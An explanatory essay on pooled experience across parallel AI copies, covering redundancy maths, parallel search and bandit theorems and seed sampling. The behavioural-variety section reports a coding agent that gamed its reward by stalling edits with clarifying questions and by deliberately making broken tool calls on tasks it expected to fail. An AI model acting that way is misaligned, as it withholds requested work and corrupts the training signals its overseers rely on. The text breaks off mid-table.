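# Redundant and diverse experience in large populations of parallel learning agents

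## Pooled experience and how it can be redundant

An AI developer can run many copies, or instances, of one trained model in parallel. The copies have the same weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model responds), but each works on its own task, often for its own user. If the developer records what every copy did and observed, and then trains the model on that record or lets the copies search it, each copy can benefit from what happened to the others. The combined record is the population's pooled experience.

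How much a population learns from pooled experience depends on more than its size. A thousand copies that do the same task in the same way produce a thousand records of nearly the same event. Redundancy is the share of pooled experience that adds nothing to the rest, and predicting how fast a widely deployed system will improve requires estimating it. Developers can make copies behave differently so that they learn more, but this makes the copies harder to test.

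### Who expects copies to gain by pooling

The best-known version of the claim comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist and Nobel laureate in physics. His lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) compares digital computers with brains and with analog machines that would imitate brains. What an analog machine learns depends on the quirks of its hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. A younger machine can acquire the knowledge only by mimicking the older one's outputs, which Hinton calls a slow and painful kind of education. Digital hardware can run exactly the same model on many machines, so thousands of copies can look at thousands of different datasets and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Hinton holds that this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.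 By June 2025, he put the digital advantage over people in sharing information at a factor of millions, according to the abstract on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page.

All copies start from the same weights. Each processes its own batch of data and computes how every weight should change to reduce its errors. Because a given weight plays the same part in every copy, a central program can average the proposed changes. For a single step of ordinary training on batches of equal size, this average equals the change that one model would have computed from all the batches together. If a thousand copies all receive the same batch, however, the average is exactly the change that one of them would have computed alone. The word "different" in Hinton's abstract therefore matters a great deal. His factor of millions compares how fast information moves between copies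 with how fast it moves between people, and doesn't measure how much of that information is new.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, applies the idea to AI copies working across the economy. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), Patel argued that language models lacked the ability to get better with practice, which is what makes employees useful. He compared correcting a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake, so the next has only written notes to go on. A model loses whatever it learns about a user's taste when the session ends. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as well as a human, for any white-collar work. He expects dramatic change after that, because such models could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies". One AI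 would in effect be learning every job in the world, and it might become a superintelligence quite rapidly without further progress in algorithms.

Patel's later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes the mechanism in more detail. He credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the idea that agents would do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind model", which would distil it in batches. The agents could be quite specialised. Patel thought human-level learning on the job might still take five to ten years, would arrive in stages, and would not give its first inventor a runaway lead, since rivals would soon see how it worked and copy it.

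Patel makes the boldest statement in a third essay, Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*. In it, a central AI manager, "mega-Sundar" (after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai), sends out copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision. Patel compares this to Tesla's driving software, which learns from the driving records of millions of drivers, though he expects the central AI to absorb knowledge more efficiently than by averaging. He also argues that because larger human populations have come up with ideas faster, a firm with millions of AIs should too, through lucky mistakes and deliberate experiments. He was "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

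Patel's appeal to history has a gap, because the people in a large human population differ from one another and make different mistakes. The same essay praises a firm of copies because everything in it would flow "from a single coherent vision". Perhaps a firm could be both varied and coherent, and Patel does give his copies different specialities, which would supply some variety. But he makes no allowance for copies that would all have made the same lucky mistake.

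Others doubt that the pooling happens at all. A Korean opinion piece, OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (roughly, "Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), objects that today's large language models do most of their learning before release, and that a chatbot that seems to learn during a conversation is only rereading stored text, with its weights unchanged. It adds that signals from different servers could conflict, with one raising a weight while another lowers it. The objection about timing is right for most chatbots, but their experience can still be pooled, since a developer can collect the data first and train later. As for conflict, averaging usefully cancels differences that arise by chance, but if two copies disagree because their customers need different things, the average may serve neither customer.

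### Policy, reward and shared data

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses an action in a situation. A reward is a number that scores the outcome. In reinforcement learning, a training program runs the policy, records situations, actions and rewards, and then adjusts the policy's weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. When many copies of an agent run the same policy and send their records to one training program, they all contribute to the same adjustment and receive the adjusted policy.

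At least one company does this with paying users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding agent Composer. The company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards and computes new weights. It then runs test suites to check for regressions and deploys the updated model. A full cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with live users, the procedure raised the rate at which the agent's edits survived in the codebase by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and the process falls short of Patel's employee, who remembers how one particular client likes things done, but it is pooled experience in the full sense.

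Copies can also pool experience as text, without changing their weights. Wilson (2026), in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, a draft from the company Mozilla.ai, proposes a system named cq in which agents write down what they learned for other agents to look up. Wilson argues that agents everywhere waste computation by independently rediscovering the same failures. His design has a private store for each agent, a shared store for each organisation, and a public commons, where entries are added only after human review. A later release, *cq exchange*, offers private namespaces and a public commons. In June 2026 Stack Overflow (2026), which runs the question-and-answer site for programmers, announced a similar service that directs an agent to search before it attempts a problem and to contribute a post only where the collection has a gap.

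Whether copies pool their experience as weights or as text affects what is kept. Suppose one copy in a million observes something important. A plain average of weight changes shrinks that copy's contribution by a factor of a million, unless the training program gives it extra weight or takes larger steps. In a searchable text store, the observation can become an entry that any copy may find, if it is true and somebody recognises its importance. But text can also lose information. Patel reports that Claude Code, a coding agent, would often undo a hard-won optimisation after condensing its session into a summary, because the summary omitted the reason for the change.

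### Exact repeats, noisy repeats and new situations

People often speak of "duplicate experience" as if it were one thing. It helps to separate three cases.

An exact repeat has the same situation, action and outcome, with no chance involved. For example, ten copies of a model might run the same command on the same files and get the same error message. Once it is clear that the command is deterministic, nine of the ten records add nothing. Copies with identical weights may not produce exact repeats, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and, according to the OhmyNews piece, even the arithmetic can differ slightly on different hardware. But records that reach the same error message by slightly different routes also add nothing new.

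In a noisy repeat, an agent takes the same action in the same situation, but the outcome depends partly on chance. For example, Composer proposes the same kind of edit to many users, and some keep it while others don't. More repeats make the estimated average more precise, but each adds less than the one before, because the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations. Estimating a rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 observations, and a standard error of a tenth of a point takes 250,000. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor report that their training objective is noisy and that they need large batches to see progress, even when the data come from the same version of the model they are training. Much of the apparent repetition in a fleet like this is therefore useful.

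A new situation, such as an unfamiliar codebase or a request that no user had made before, contains something that no number of repeats would have shown. Whether something is new depends on the learner. A learner may learn the same thing from two records that are worded quite differently. Researchers call such pairs semantic duplicates, and experiments on training data have measured their effect. But two records that look almost alike may differ in the one detail that matters, such as a version number.

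### Situational and behavioural variety

Records in a pool have situational variety when the copies meet different tasks, users or places, for example when a thousand programmers bring them a thousand different bugs. A widely used product gets a lot of this variety automatically. Records have behavioural variety when copies act differently in the same situation, for example when a thousand copies face one bug and try five different repairs between them.

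Neither kind fully replaces the other. Agents working only in one company's codebase won't find out what another company's codebase contains, however imaginatively they explore. A policy that never takes a certain action will never produce a record of its results, even with very diverse users. The two kinds interact because actions determine which situations come next. Two copies that start on the same task and make different choices in the first ten minutes may face quite different problems an hour later.

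Cursor's training of Composer shows how agents' behaviour can narrow while their users remain varied. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and because it incurred no penalty for code it did not write, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. According to Jackson and colleagues, the rate of editing would have fallen sharply if this had continued, but they caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, every copy would have received the same habit with the next set of weights, and the pool would have held fewer and fewer records of how risky edits turn out, even though those records might have corrected the habit.

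The same team found that filtering had left another gap in its data. It had at first thrown out examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Training then produced a model that deliberately made broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since those attempts never earned a bad score. The team fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. So judging the variety of pooled experience safely requires checking what the pool kept, not just what the copies did.

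### How many independent observations a population is worth

For averages there is a standard formula. Suppose n copies each measure the same quantity, with equally variable errors, and suppose the errors of any two copies have correlation r. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent observations that would be as informative as the correlated ones, is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If each observation has variance v, the average of n independent observations has variance v/n. If every pair of observations has correlation r, the covariances between pairs also contribute, and the variance of the average becomes (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). Setting this equal to v/m and solving for m gives the equivalent number of independent observations, m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

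With r = 0 the copies count in full, and with r = 1 they count as one. The surprise lies in what a small correlation does to a large population. For r = 0.01, a correlation that would be hard to notice in any single pair:

| Copies | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 |

As n grows, the effective size approaches but never exceeds 1/r. The last 999,000 copies in the table together add only nine independent observations. This is because each copy's error has a part that all copies share and a part of its own. The individual parts cancel out as the number of copies grows, but the shared part remains, whether it comes from a flaw in the shared weights, a mistake in the scoring program, or something unusual about the day on which all the copies took their measurements.

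The formula assumes that the copies all estimate one number by a plain average, that their errors are equally variable, and that every pair has the same correlation. The last assumption can be relaxed, because the result stays exact for a plain average if r is the mean correlation over all pairs. The result therefore depends heavily on how many pairs are correlated. For example, 1,000 copies spread over 100 customers, ten to a customer, are worth about 526 independent observations if the correlation is 0.1 between copies at the same customer and zero otherwise. If the correlation is 0.1 between all pairs, they are worth about 10. Errors that come from the weights, which all copies share, can therefore do much more damage than errors that come from a customer's peculiarities.

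The correlation can also be negative if one copy's errors tend to offset another's. With 100 copies and r = −0.005, the formula gives an effective size of 198. A developer can sometimes get this effect by spreading copies over a range of conditions rather than letting each draw its conditions by chance.

Effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated. The same million copies may be worth 100 observations for estimating how well the model writes unit tests on average, and far more than 100 for some other question. The importance-weight effective sample size is a separate quantity that measures how many samples from one policy still count after a training program reweights them for a different policy.

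### Rare events

The formula would mislead badly about events that matter even if they happen once, such as a security hole, a dangerous drug interaction, or an unusual input that makes a program delete files. For these, people want to know the chance that at least one copy will encounter the event rather than the average across copies.

If each copy has an independent chance p of seeing it, the chance that at least one of n copies does is

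1 − (1 − p)^n

since (1 − p)^n is the chance that all of them miss it. With p at one in a million and a million copies, this comes to 63%. Three million copies would raise it to 95%. Someone who had read "a million copies count as 100" off the table above and put 100 into this formula would have got 0.01%, wrong by a factor of more than 6,000. Copies that are almost worthless for sharpening an average can still be well worth having as lookouts.

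The 63% figure, however, also assumes that each copy has an independent chance of seeing the event. Suppose instead that the million copies work in 1,000 groups of 1,000, and all the copies in a group meet exactly the same situations. Then there are only 1,000 independent chances, and the probability that any copy sees the event drops to 0.1%. The expected number of sightings is still one, because in the rare cases where one copy sees the event, all 1,000 copies in its group see it.

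The value of p depends partly on how the copies behave. Suppose a fault appears only when a copy takes an unusual action in a certain situation. If the situation comes up in one task out of a thousand, and the policy then takes that action one time in a thousand, p is one in a million and the calculation above applies. If further training makes the policy more consistent, so that it takes the unusual action only one time in a million, p falls to one in a billion, and a million copies have a 0.1% chance of finding the fault. If the policy never takes the action, p is zero, whatever the size of the population. This is probably the strongest argument for behavioural variety, though it holds only if such faults exist and the unusual actions are safe to try.

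Even after an agent sees the event once, a person or system must also recognize that the record is important, and a single record is unlikely to stand out in noisy training on large batches.

### What each further copy adds

Information theory provides a more general way to do the accounting, one that covers averages, rare events and everything between. Let T be whatever the population wants to learn about, and let X1 to Xn be the records of the n copies. Write I(T; X) for the amount by which X reduces uncertainty about T, measured in bits, and use a vertical bar for "given what is already known". The chain rule of information is then

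I(T; X1, …, Xn) = I(T; X1) + I(T; X2 | X1) + … + I(T; Xn | X1, …, Xn−1)

The information in the pool is what the first copy provides, plus what each later copy adds to the copies before it. The order of the copies doesn't change the total, but it does affect how credit is divided, because whichever copy reports first gets the credit for what several of them found.

Suppose that exactly one of eight packages in a software project is faulty, each is equally likely to be the faulty one, and each copy has time to test only one. Identifying the faulty package requires three bits of information. A copy that tests package A supplies about 0.54 bits, since the likely result ("A is fine") rules out only one of the eight possibilities. A second copy adds nothing if it also tests A, so even seven thousand copies that all test A supply only 0.54 bits in total. If the second copy tests B instead, it adds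 about 0.52 bits, and seven copies that each test a different package supply all three bits.

Noisy repeats fall between these extremes. Suppose the copies estimate one unknown number, and the initial uncertainty about it and the random error in each observation are normally distributed with the same variance. One observation gives half a bit of information about the number, a hundred independent observations give 3.3 bits, and a million give about 10. Once the sample is large, doubling it adds only about half a bit, so even independent copies are largely redundant in this sense when they all work on the same question. This is a reason to move copies to new questions well before their errors become correlated.

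A copy's experience can also add more information when combined with another copy's than it would alone. Suppose one copy reports that a build fails with version 82 of some tool, and another reports that the same build succeeds with version 81. Neither report alone identifies the version as the cause, but together they come close. The chain rule allows for this, because I(T; X2 | X1) can be larger than I(T; X2). A pool that discarded the second report because it concerned the same build would lose the comparison between versions.

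In practice, nobody can compute these terms for a fleet of coding agents, because that would require a complete probability model of everything the agents might learn. The rule is useful mainly as a reminder to look at what each record adds to the existing pool instead of just counting records.

### A thousand coding agents and one broken library

In February 2026 a new version of setuptools, a packaging tool that many Python projects rely on, removed a component called pkg_resources. OpenStack's *setuptools v82.0.0 breaks a bunch of things by removing pkg_resources* (2026), a message on a developers' mailing list, reported that this had broken builds of Kolla, one part of the open-source cloud platform OpenStack. One contributor filed a bug report and submitted a patch to pin setuptools to an older version, and another pointed to the modules that replace the missing component. Fedora Project's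 *Setuptools 82+* (2026) estimated in March that about 130 packages in the Linux distribution Fedora would fail to build after the upgrade, and described a planned compatibility package for projects that could not yet adapt.

Suppose 1,000 coding agents, all copies of one model, run into this fault over one day, at even intervals of about 86 seconds. An agent needs 30 minutes to diagnose the fault alone, but only one minute to apply a lesson that is already in the pool. (These figures are invented for illustration.) The total work the agents do depends on when the lesson reaches the others.

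| When the lesson reaches the other copies | Copies that diagnose the fault alone | Total agent-hours |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the first copy finishes | 21 | 27 |
| After five hours | 209 | 118 |
| Overnight | 1,000 | 500 |

Even instant pooling leaves 21 copies doing the same diagnosis, because 20 others hit the fault while the first was still working on it. The five-hour row corresponds to a cycle like Cursor's, on the generous assumption that a single cycle would be enough to teach the lesson. The figures also depend heavily on the even spacing. If all 1,000 agents start a scheduled build at midnight, they all begin the diagnosis together, nobody has posted anything yet, and instant pooling saves nothing unless something tells most of them to wait. (How much a group can gain when its members search at the same time without communicating is a question with exact theorems.)

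On these numbers, overnight pooling wastes some 470 agent-hours and probably gains little in return. By the chain rule, a second report that setuptools 82 breaks the build adds almost no information. But the failures may have different causes. In a follow-up on the mailing list (OpenStack, 2026), a developer attributed the vast majority, but not all, of the failures across several projects to old versions of one helper library, pbr. Reports from the remaining projects would be new. Instant pooling should preserve most of these, because an agent whose build still fails after it applies the posted fix has to keep looking, and can then post what it finds.

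Alternative repairs are more at risk of being missed. The maintainers in the real case could pin the old version, move to the replacement modules, update the helper library, or install a compatibility package. Pinning is quick but leaves the project on an old release. If the first agent to finish posts the pin, later agents will apply it, see their builds pass, and have no reason to try anything else. If the agents pool their experience overnight instead, each of the 1,000 finds its own repair, and the next morning's record might allow a comparison.

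It might if the agents differ. If the shared policy chooses the pin 99% of the time, the morning's record will contain about ten other repairs. At 99.99%, the record has only about a 10% chance of containing even one, and the developer learns from 1,000 diagnoses only what 21 would have shown.

Confirmation raises a similar difficulty. In Wilson's design, an entry gains credibility as other agents report that it solved their problem. He wants these reports to come from varied sources, chiefly to prevent manipulation, but the requirement also makes statistical sense. If 979 agents apply the pin and report success, and the errors in their reports have a correlation of 0.01, the reports provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. That is plenty to establish that the pin gets builds to pass, but none of the 979 agents has tested whether another repair would have been better.

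## Mathematical results on parallel search and exploration

A thousand coding agents that all start the same build at midnight face a standard problem in the theory of parallel computing, in which many searchers look for one thing at the same time and can't communicate. Computer scientists measure the group's gain by its speed-up, the time one searcher needs divided by the time the group needs for the same result. A speed-up of k from k searchers means that no work was wasted.

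Identical deterministic searchers have a speed-up of exactly 1, no matter how many there are. They all look in the same place at every step, so the group finds the target no sooner than one searcher would alone. To do better, they need either a plan for dividing the work or some randomness in their behavior.

### Searching boxes without coordination

Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2015), in *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, imagined an endless row of boxes, with a treasure placed in one of them by an adversary who knows the searchers' program. At each step every searcher opens one box. Early boxes matter more, so the searchers aim to find a treasure in box x in a time that is short compared with x. A lone searcher opens the boxes in order and needs x steps. If k searchers are numbered from 1 to k, searcher i can open boxes i, i + k, i + 2k, and so on, which gives a speed-up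 of k.

The numbered plan is fragile because if one searcher crashes, nobody opens its remaining boxes. Fraigniaud and his co-authors give a subtler example, in which two searchers take alternate boxes but one has an extra box in its list by mistake. After that, both open the same boxes, and half of the remaining row is never opened.

They therefore asked how well searchers can do if they all run the same program, never communicate, and differ only in their coin flips. The best possible speed-up is

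(k/4) × (1 + 1/k)^2

A simple program achieves it. Each searcher opens two random boxes among the first k + 1, then two more among the first 2(k + 1), then two among the first 3(k + 1), and so on, never opening the same box twice. The harder half of the paper proves that no other uncoordinated program can do better.

For 100 searchers, the formula gives a speedup of about 25. An example with the treasure in box 10,000 shows why the speedup is not 100. A lone searcher needs 10,000 steps to reach that box, and a coordinated group needs 100. Under the random program, the searchers' range does not include box 10,000 until about step 200. One of them then opens it after about another 190 steps on average, for a total of about 390. The searchers could widen their range faster, but they would then open each box already in range less often.

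An adversary is a harsh assumption, since bugs don't usually hide on purpose. In a follow-up, Korman and Rodeh (2018), in *Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure*, made the list finite and placed the treasure in a random box. They still judged each search by comparing its time with the box's place in the list, so a ten-step delay counts for more when the treasure is near the front. The best speed-up is then

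k(k + 1) / (3k − 1)

which is about 34 for 100 searchers. In the program that achieves it, each searcher opens one new random box among the first k, then one among the first 2k, and so on to the end of the list, after which it opens whatever it has left. This favours early boxes while keeping the overlap between searchers fairly low.

The searchers do even better if early boxes have no special importance. In *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, Korman and Rodeh (2018) considered M equally likely boxes and measured only the average time until somebody finds the treasure. The best program is for each searcher to keep opening random boxes that it hasn't opened before. With k searchers, the average time is about M/(k + 1), compared with M/(2k) for a coordinated group and M/2 for a lone searcher. The speed-up over a lone searcher is (k + 1)/2, or about 50 for 100 searchers.

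| Searchers | Adversary, endless list | Random box, early boxes matter more | Random box, all boxes matter equally | Full coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 33.8 | 50.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 250.5 | 333.8 | 500.5 | 1,000 |

Large groups that search without coordination are slower than coordinated groups by a factor of two to four, and this factor doesn't get worse as the group grows. Small uncoordinated groups gain very little over a single searcher. Against an adversary, for example, two uncoordinated searchers are only 12.5% faster than one.

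### Why randomness recovers so much

The reason is the same one that makes many copies good at detecting rare events. If N is the chance that one searcher has not yet opened the right box, the chance that all k have missed it is only N^k.

With 100 searchers and 10,000 equally likely boxes, a coordinated group opens every box by step 100. By then each uncoordinated searcher has opened only 1% of the boxes, so N is 0.99, and the chance that all of them have missed the treasure is 0.99^100, or 37%. Together they have opened about 63% of the boxes, and the other 37% of their openings were repeats. The chance of a miss falls to 13% at step 200 and below 5% at step 300.

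Most of the waste comes late, when the group has already opened most of the boxes and a random pick usually lands on one of those. At step 50 the gap is still modest, with a 39% probability that the uncoordinated group has found the treasure, against 50% for the coordinated one. On average, the coordinated group finds the treasure at about step 50 and the uncoordinated group at about step 99.

Memory matters very little in a large group. Korman and Rodeh also analysed searchers that forget which boxes they have opened and pick from the whole list every time. Their average time is about M/k instead of M/(k + 1), so the group of 100 averages about 100 steps instead of 99. Forgetting would double a lone searcher's average time, but a searcher in a large group is far more likely to repeat another searcher's work than its own.

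What should the searchers do if they know that some boxes are likelier than others? One might expect each of them to start with the likeliest box, but this is wrong. Korman and Rodeh found the best uncoordinated program for any known set of odds, and they illustrate it with two searchers and three boxes whose chances of holding the treasure are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The best rule is to open the likeliest box first with probability 0.6 and the second likeliest with probability 0.4. Working through their example gives these average times:

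| Rule | One searcher | Two searchers |
|---|---|---|
| Open boxes in order of likelihood | 1.67 steps | 1.67 steps |
| Best uncoordinated random rule | 1.84 steps | 1.46 steps |
| Full coordination | – | 1.17 steps |

A pair of searchers does better with the random rule, even though each searcher does worse with it alone. This is a clear case for behavioural variety. A developer who tested single copies and kept the highest-scoring rule would choose the one under which a second copy adds nothing.

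If the searchers know only which boxes are more likely, and not by how much, they can use a version of the program for the endless list. Korman and Rodeh proved that this version's average time is at most about four times the coordinated time plus ten steps.

Uncoordinated programs are also robust. If up to f of the k searchers may crash, the others still do at least as well as a planned group of k − f, and no coordinated plan could guarantee more in the worst case. Fraigniaud and colleagues showed that the speed-up also holds when the searchers have somewhat different lists, provided that the relative error in each box's position shrinks to zero further down the list. They suggest that it may be worth abandoning coordination altogether in such conditions. That seems reasonable when messages are unreliable or add a lot of overhead. But when a central server can assign tasks and detect crashes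 with little overhead, abandoning coordination sacrifices a substantial factor of two to four.

### Random walks from a shared starting point

The box model lets a searcher look anywhere at any time. But a robot in a building, or an agent halfway through a long task, can reach new situations only from the one it is in. The simplest model of this constraint is a random walk on a graph, a network of nodes joined by edges. At each step, a walker moves to a random neighbour of its current node.

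Alon, Avin and colleagues (2007), in *Many Random Walks Are Faster Than One*, studied the average time that k independent random walkers starting at the same node take to visit every node of a graph together. The speed-up over a single walker depends heavily on the graph. It is k on a complete graph, where every node is connected to every other, as long as there are no more walkers than nodes. It is proportional to k on expanders, sparse networks without bottlenecks. But on a cycle, where the nodes form a ring, it grows only as the logarithm of k, so replacing 100 walkers with 10,000 roughly doubles the speed-up.

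On a ring, walkers that start from one node can go in only two directions, so they all cover the same ground. Extra walkers help only because the luckiest of a large number gets ahead of the rest. On a well-connected graph, the walkers spread out, and each one's position soon has almost nothing to do with where it started. The number of steps this takes is called the mixing time. After that, the walkers explore different regions nearly independently. Alon's team proved that if all nodes have equally many neighbours, a short mixing time guarantees a speed-up nearly proportional to k, the number of walkers.

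One graph can show both kinds of behaviour. On a square grid of n nodes whose opposite edges join up, the speed-up from k walkers is proportional to k when k is at most log n, but is much smaller than k when k exceeds (log n)^3. Adding walkers to a graph that a small group explores efficiently can therefore produce mostly repeat visits.

On a barbell graph, which consists of two complete graphs joined by a path, a few walkers can speed up exploration far more than their number would suggest. A lone walker that starts in the middle enters one end and takes a very long time to get out, so it needs on the order of n^2 steps to visit all n vertices. If about log n walkers start in the middle, at least one probably enters each end, and the time drops to the order of n. Similarly, an agent that easily gets stuck in one half of a problem could benefit a lot from a few other agents, even exact copies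 of it, as long as chance sends some of them into the other half.

Starting the walkers in different places can help much more than adding walkers. Rivera, Sauerwald and Sylvester (2020), in *Multiple Random Walks on Graphs*, compared the worst starting positions with random ones spread over the graph. Covering a cycle of n nodes with k walkers takes time of order n^2/log k from the worst positions, but only about (n/k)^2 × (log k)^2 from random ones. With 100 walkers, and ignoring constant factors, the speed-ups over a single walker are about 5 and about 470. The second speed-up can exceed 100 because the time a random walker takes to cover a stretch grows with the square of its length, so dividing the cycle into short stretches saves more time than it would for a walker moving straight ahead. On expanders, the two kinds of start give the same result up to a constant factor.

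Rivera and his co-authors explain the difference using what they call the partial mixing time, the time until a chosen number of the k walkers have spread out. Waiting for all of them is often needlessly slow. The best number to wait for is proportional to k on an expander, about the square root of k on a binary tree, and about log k on a cycle.

Real agents don't move at random, and a purposeful one would walk round the ring in n steps, so the exact speed-ups shouldn't carry over to a fleet of coding agents. But the structure of the environment probably matters for them too. Copies can start from the same place and still gather varied experience if different early choices quickly lead to different situations. If all early choices lead through the same situations, the variety has to come from different starting points, such as different users or tasks.

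### Noisy options and rounds of communication

In the box model, one look at a box is conclusive, so a second look adds nothing. When outcomes depend partly on chance, repeats do add information, so groups might lose less by working separately. The standard model for this case is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. It has n options, or arms, each with an unknown average reward, and each pull of an arm gives a noisy sample of its reward. The players want to identify the best arm, or one nearly as good, with as few pulls per player as possible.

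If every player pulls every arm equally often and the group adds up the results at the end, k players are k times as fast as one player who does the same. But equal pulling wastes pulls when some arms are clearly bad. A good lone player drops those arms early and spends most of its pulls on the close contenders. Players who can't communicate must each find out for themselves which arms to drop.

Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2018) proved in *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* that if k players communicate exactly once, at the end, the best speed-up in general is about the square root of k, so 100 players learn only about ten times faster than one. More obvious schemes do worse. Having each player study all the arms and then taking a majority vote gives no speed-up, because the vote is reliable only if each player could have solved the problem alone. Dividing the arms among the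 players can also fail, because the best two arms may go to the same player, who then has to make the hardest comparison alone.

The scheme that works lies between these. Each player takes a random subset of 6n/√k arms and uses half its pulls to find the best arm in the subset and the other half to measure that arm more precisely. It then announces the arm and its average reward. The group ignores any arm named by √k or fewer players and picks the one with the highest average from the rest. With 10,000 players, each explores 6% of the arms, so about 600 have the best arm in their subset. The proof guarantees that on average at least 200 of those players name it, which is above the threshold of 100. The subsets overlap by design, because the group can't check a claim about an arm that only one player has explored.

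A few more exchanges recover most of the lost speed-up. In an algorithm from Hillel's team, the k players share the work equally and pool their results after each round. They then drop every arm that falls short of the best by more than a set tolerance, which they halve each round. The speed-up is then of order k, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the precision the players want. Finding an arm within 0.01 of the best takes about seven halvings.

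Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, worked out the trade-off almost exactly for players with a fixed amount of time. They count a round as a stretch of work between communications, so that R rounds include R − 1 communications, and they found that K players can achieve a speed-up of about

K^((R − 1)/R)

| Communications | 100 players | 1,000,000 players |
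|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 22 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 40 | 63,000 |
| 9 | 63 | 250,000 |

These figures omit logarithmic factors, which may be substantial, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single entry. About ln K rounds are enough for a speed-up near K, and every method needs at least about ln K / ln ln K. For a million players, these bounds are about 14 and 5 rounds, ignoring constants. If the players must instead reach a fixed level of confidence, however long it takes, the number of rounds depends on how close the two best arms are.

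This is encouraging for developers who pool experience in batches, because a few well-timed exchanges provide most of the benefit of continuous communication when the choice is among a fixed set of options. The exchanges must happen before the question is settled. A five-hour training cycle like Cursor's, for example, allows four or five rounds on a question that takes a day to settle.

### When everyone sees the same data at once

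Suppose next that every agent sees every other agent's results immediately. In a bandit, the players could then act together as one very fast learner. Reinforcement learning is harder, because an agent may need a long sequence of actions to learn anything, and many agents will be partway through such sequences at any moment.

In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) studied agents that start and act at random times in identical environments and share all their observations. They measured regret, the average reward an agent loses compared with acting optimally from the start. If sharing works well, regret per agent should fall quickly as the number of agents grows.

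Many exploration methods for a single agent use optimism. The agent works out the best case that its data still allow for each course of action, and follows the course whose best case is highest. A course it has hardly tried has a very good best case, so the agent tries it and either finds a high reward or lowers its estimate. This works well for one agent, but the rule contains no randomness, so two agents with the same data do the same thing. Sharing data more fully therefore makes parallel agents behave more alike.

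Dimakopoulou and Van Roy demonstrate this with ten parallel chains. Each agent picks a chain, can't switch afterwards, and gets a reward only at the end. The agents start with the same expected reward for every chain but are very slightly less certain about some than others. Under the optimistic rule, this difference sends every agent down the most uncertain chain. New starters move on to the next most uncertain chain only after enough agents have reached the end of the first. The optimistic rule needed 100,000 agents to match the level of regret that agents randomising their choice reached with a population of 100.

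From examples like this they derive three requirements for efficient exploration by a group:

- Adaptivity: agents use new information from the others as it arrives.
- Commitment: an agent keeps to a plan long enough to carry out a sequence of actions that will reveal something.
- Diversity: agents divide the opportunities for learning among themselves.

These requirements can conflict, because an agent that reacts to every new report may never finish anything, while one that ignores all reports will finish plans that have become pointless.

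A second example shows what happens when agents do not commit to a guess. The agents start in the middle of a chain of 100 nodes. One end gives a large reward and the other an equally large penalty, and at the outset each end is equally likely to be the good one. As soon as one agent reaches either end, all of them learn which end is good. If each agent makes a fresh random guess about the good end at every step and moves towards it, it follows a random walk. In the 150 steps allowed, it typically gets about 12 steps from its starting point, while the ends are about 50 steps away. Adding agents did not noticeably reduce the regret per agent, even when there were very many.

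The optimistic rule does well on this chain. All the agents go right, and the first to arrive finds the answer for the whole group. Uniform behaviour is harmless when any single observation would give the group all the information it needs.

### Seed sampling

Most alternatives to optimism are variations on posterior sampling. The agents keep a posterior, a probability distribution over possible environments given all the data so far. Each agent draws one environment at random from the posterior and acts as if it were the real one. Agents that draw different environments act differently, and as the data accumulate, the draws become more alike and more accurate.

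The methods differ in when each agent makes its draw. In posterior sampling per episode, an agent draws once at the start of an episode (one complete run at the task) and keeps to the resulting plan until the end. It is committed, but it can't use anything the other agents discover during the episode. In Thompson resampling, an agent makes a new draw from the latest posterior before every action. This uses all the new data, but the agent also switches plans when there are no new data, as in the 100-node chain.

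Dimakopoulou and Van Roy propose a method that separates the randomness from the data:

1. Before it starts, each agent draws a random seed, such as a list of random numbers with one for each unknown quantity. It keeps this seed throughout.
2. Whenever it has to act, the agent combines its seed with the latest shared posterior to produce one possible environment.
3. It works out the best plan for that environment and takes the first action.
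4. It adds the result to the shared data, and everyone's posterior changes accordingly.
5. It goes back to step 2 with the same seed.

Suppose the only unknown is the value of one route, and the shared estimate is 0 with a standard deviation of 10. An agent with a seed of +1 acts as if the route were worth 0 + 10 = 10, and an agent with a seed of −1 acts as if it were worth −10. The first agent tries the route and the second tries something else, and both persist because their seeds don't change. After several reports, the estimate might be 4 with a standard deviation of 1. The agents then act as if the route were worth 5 and 3. Their disagreement shrinks only where there are data, and nobody has to switch off exploration.

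| Method | When the agent's guess changes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic rule | When new data arrive | Diversity |
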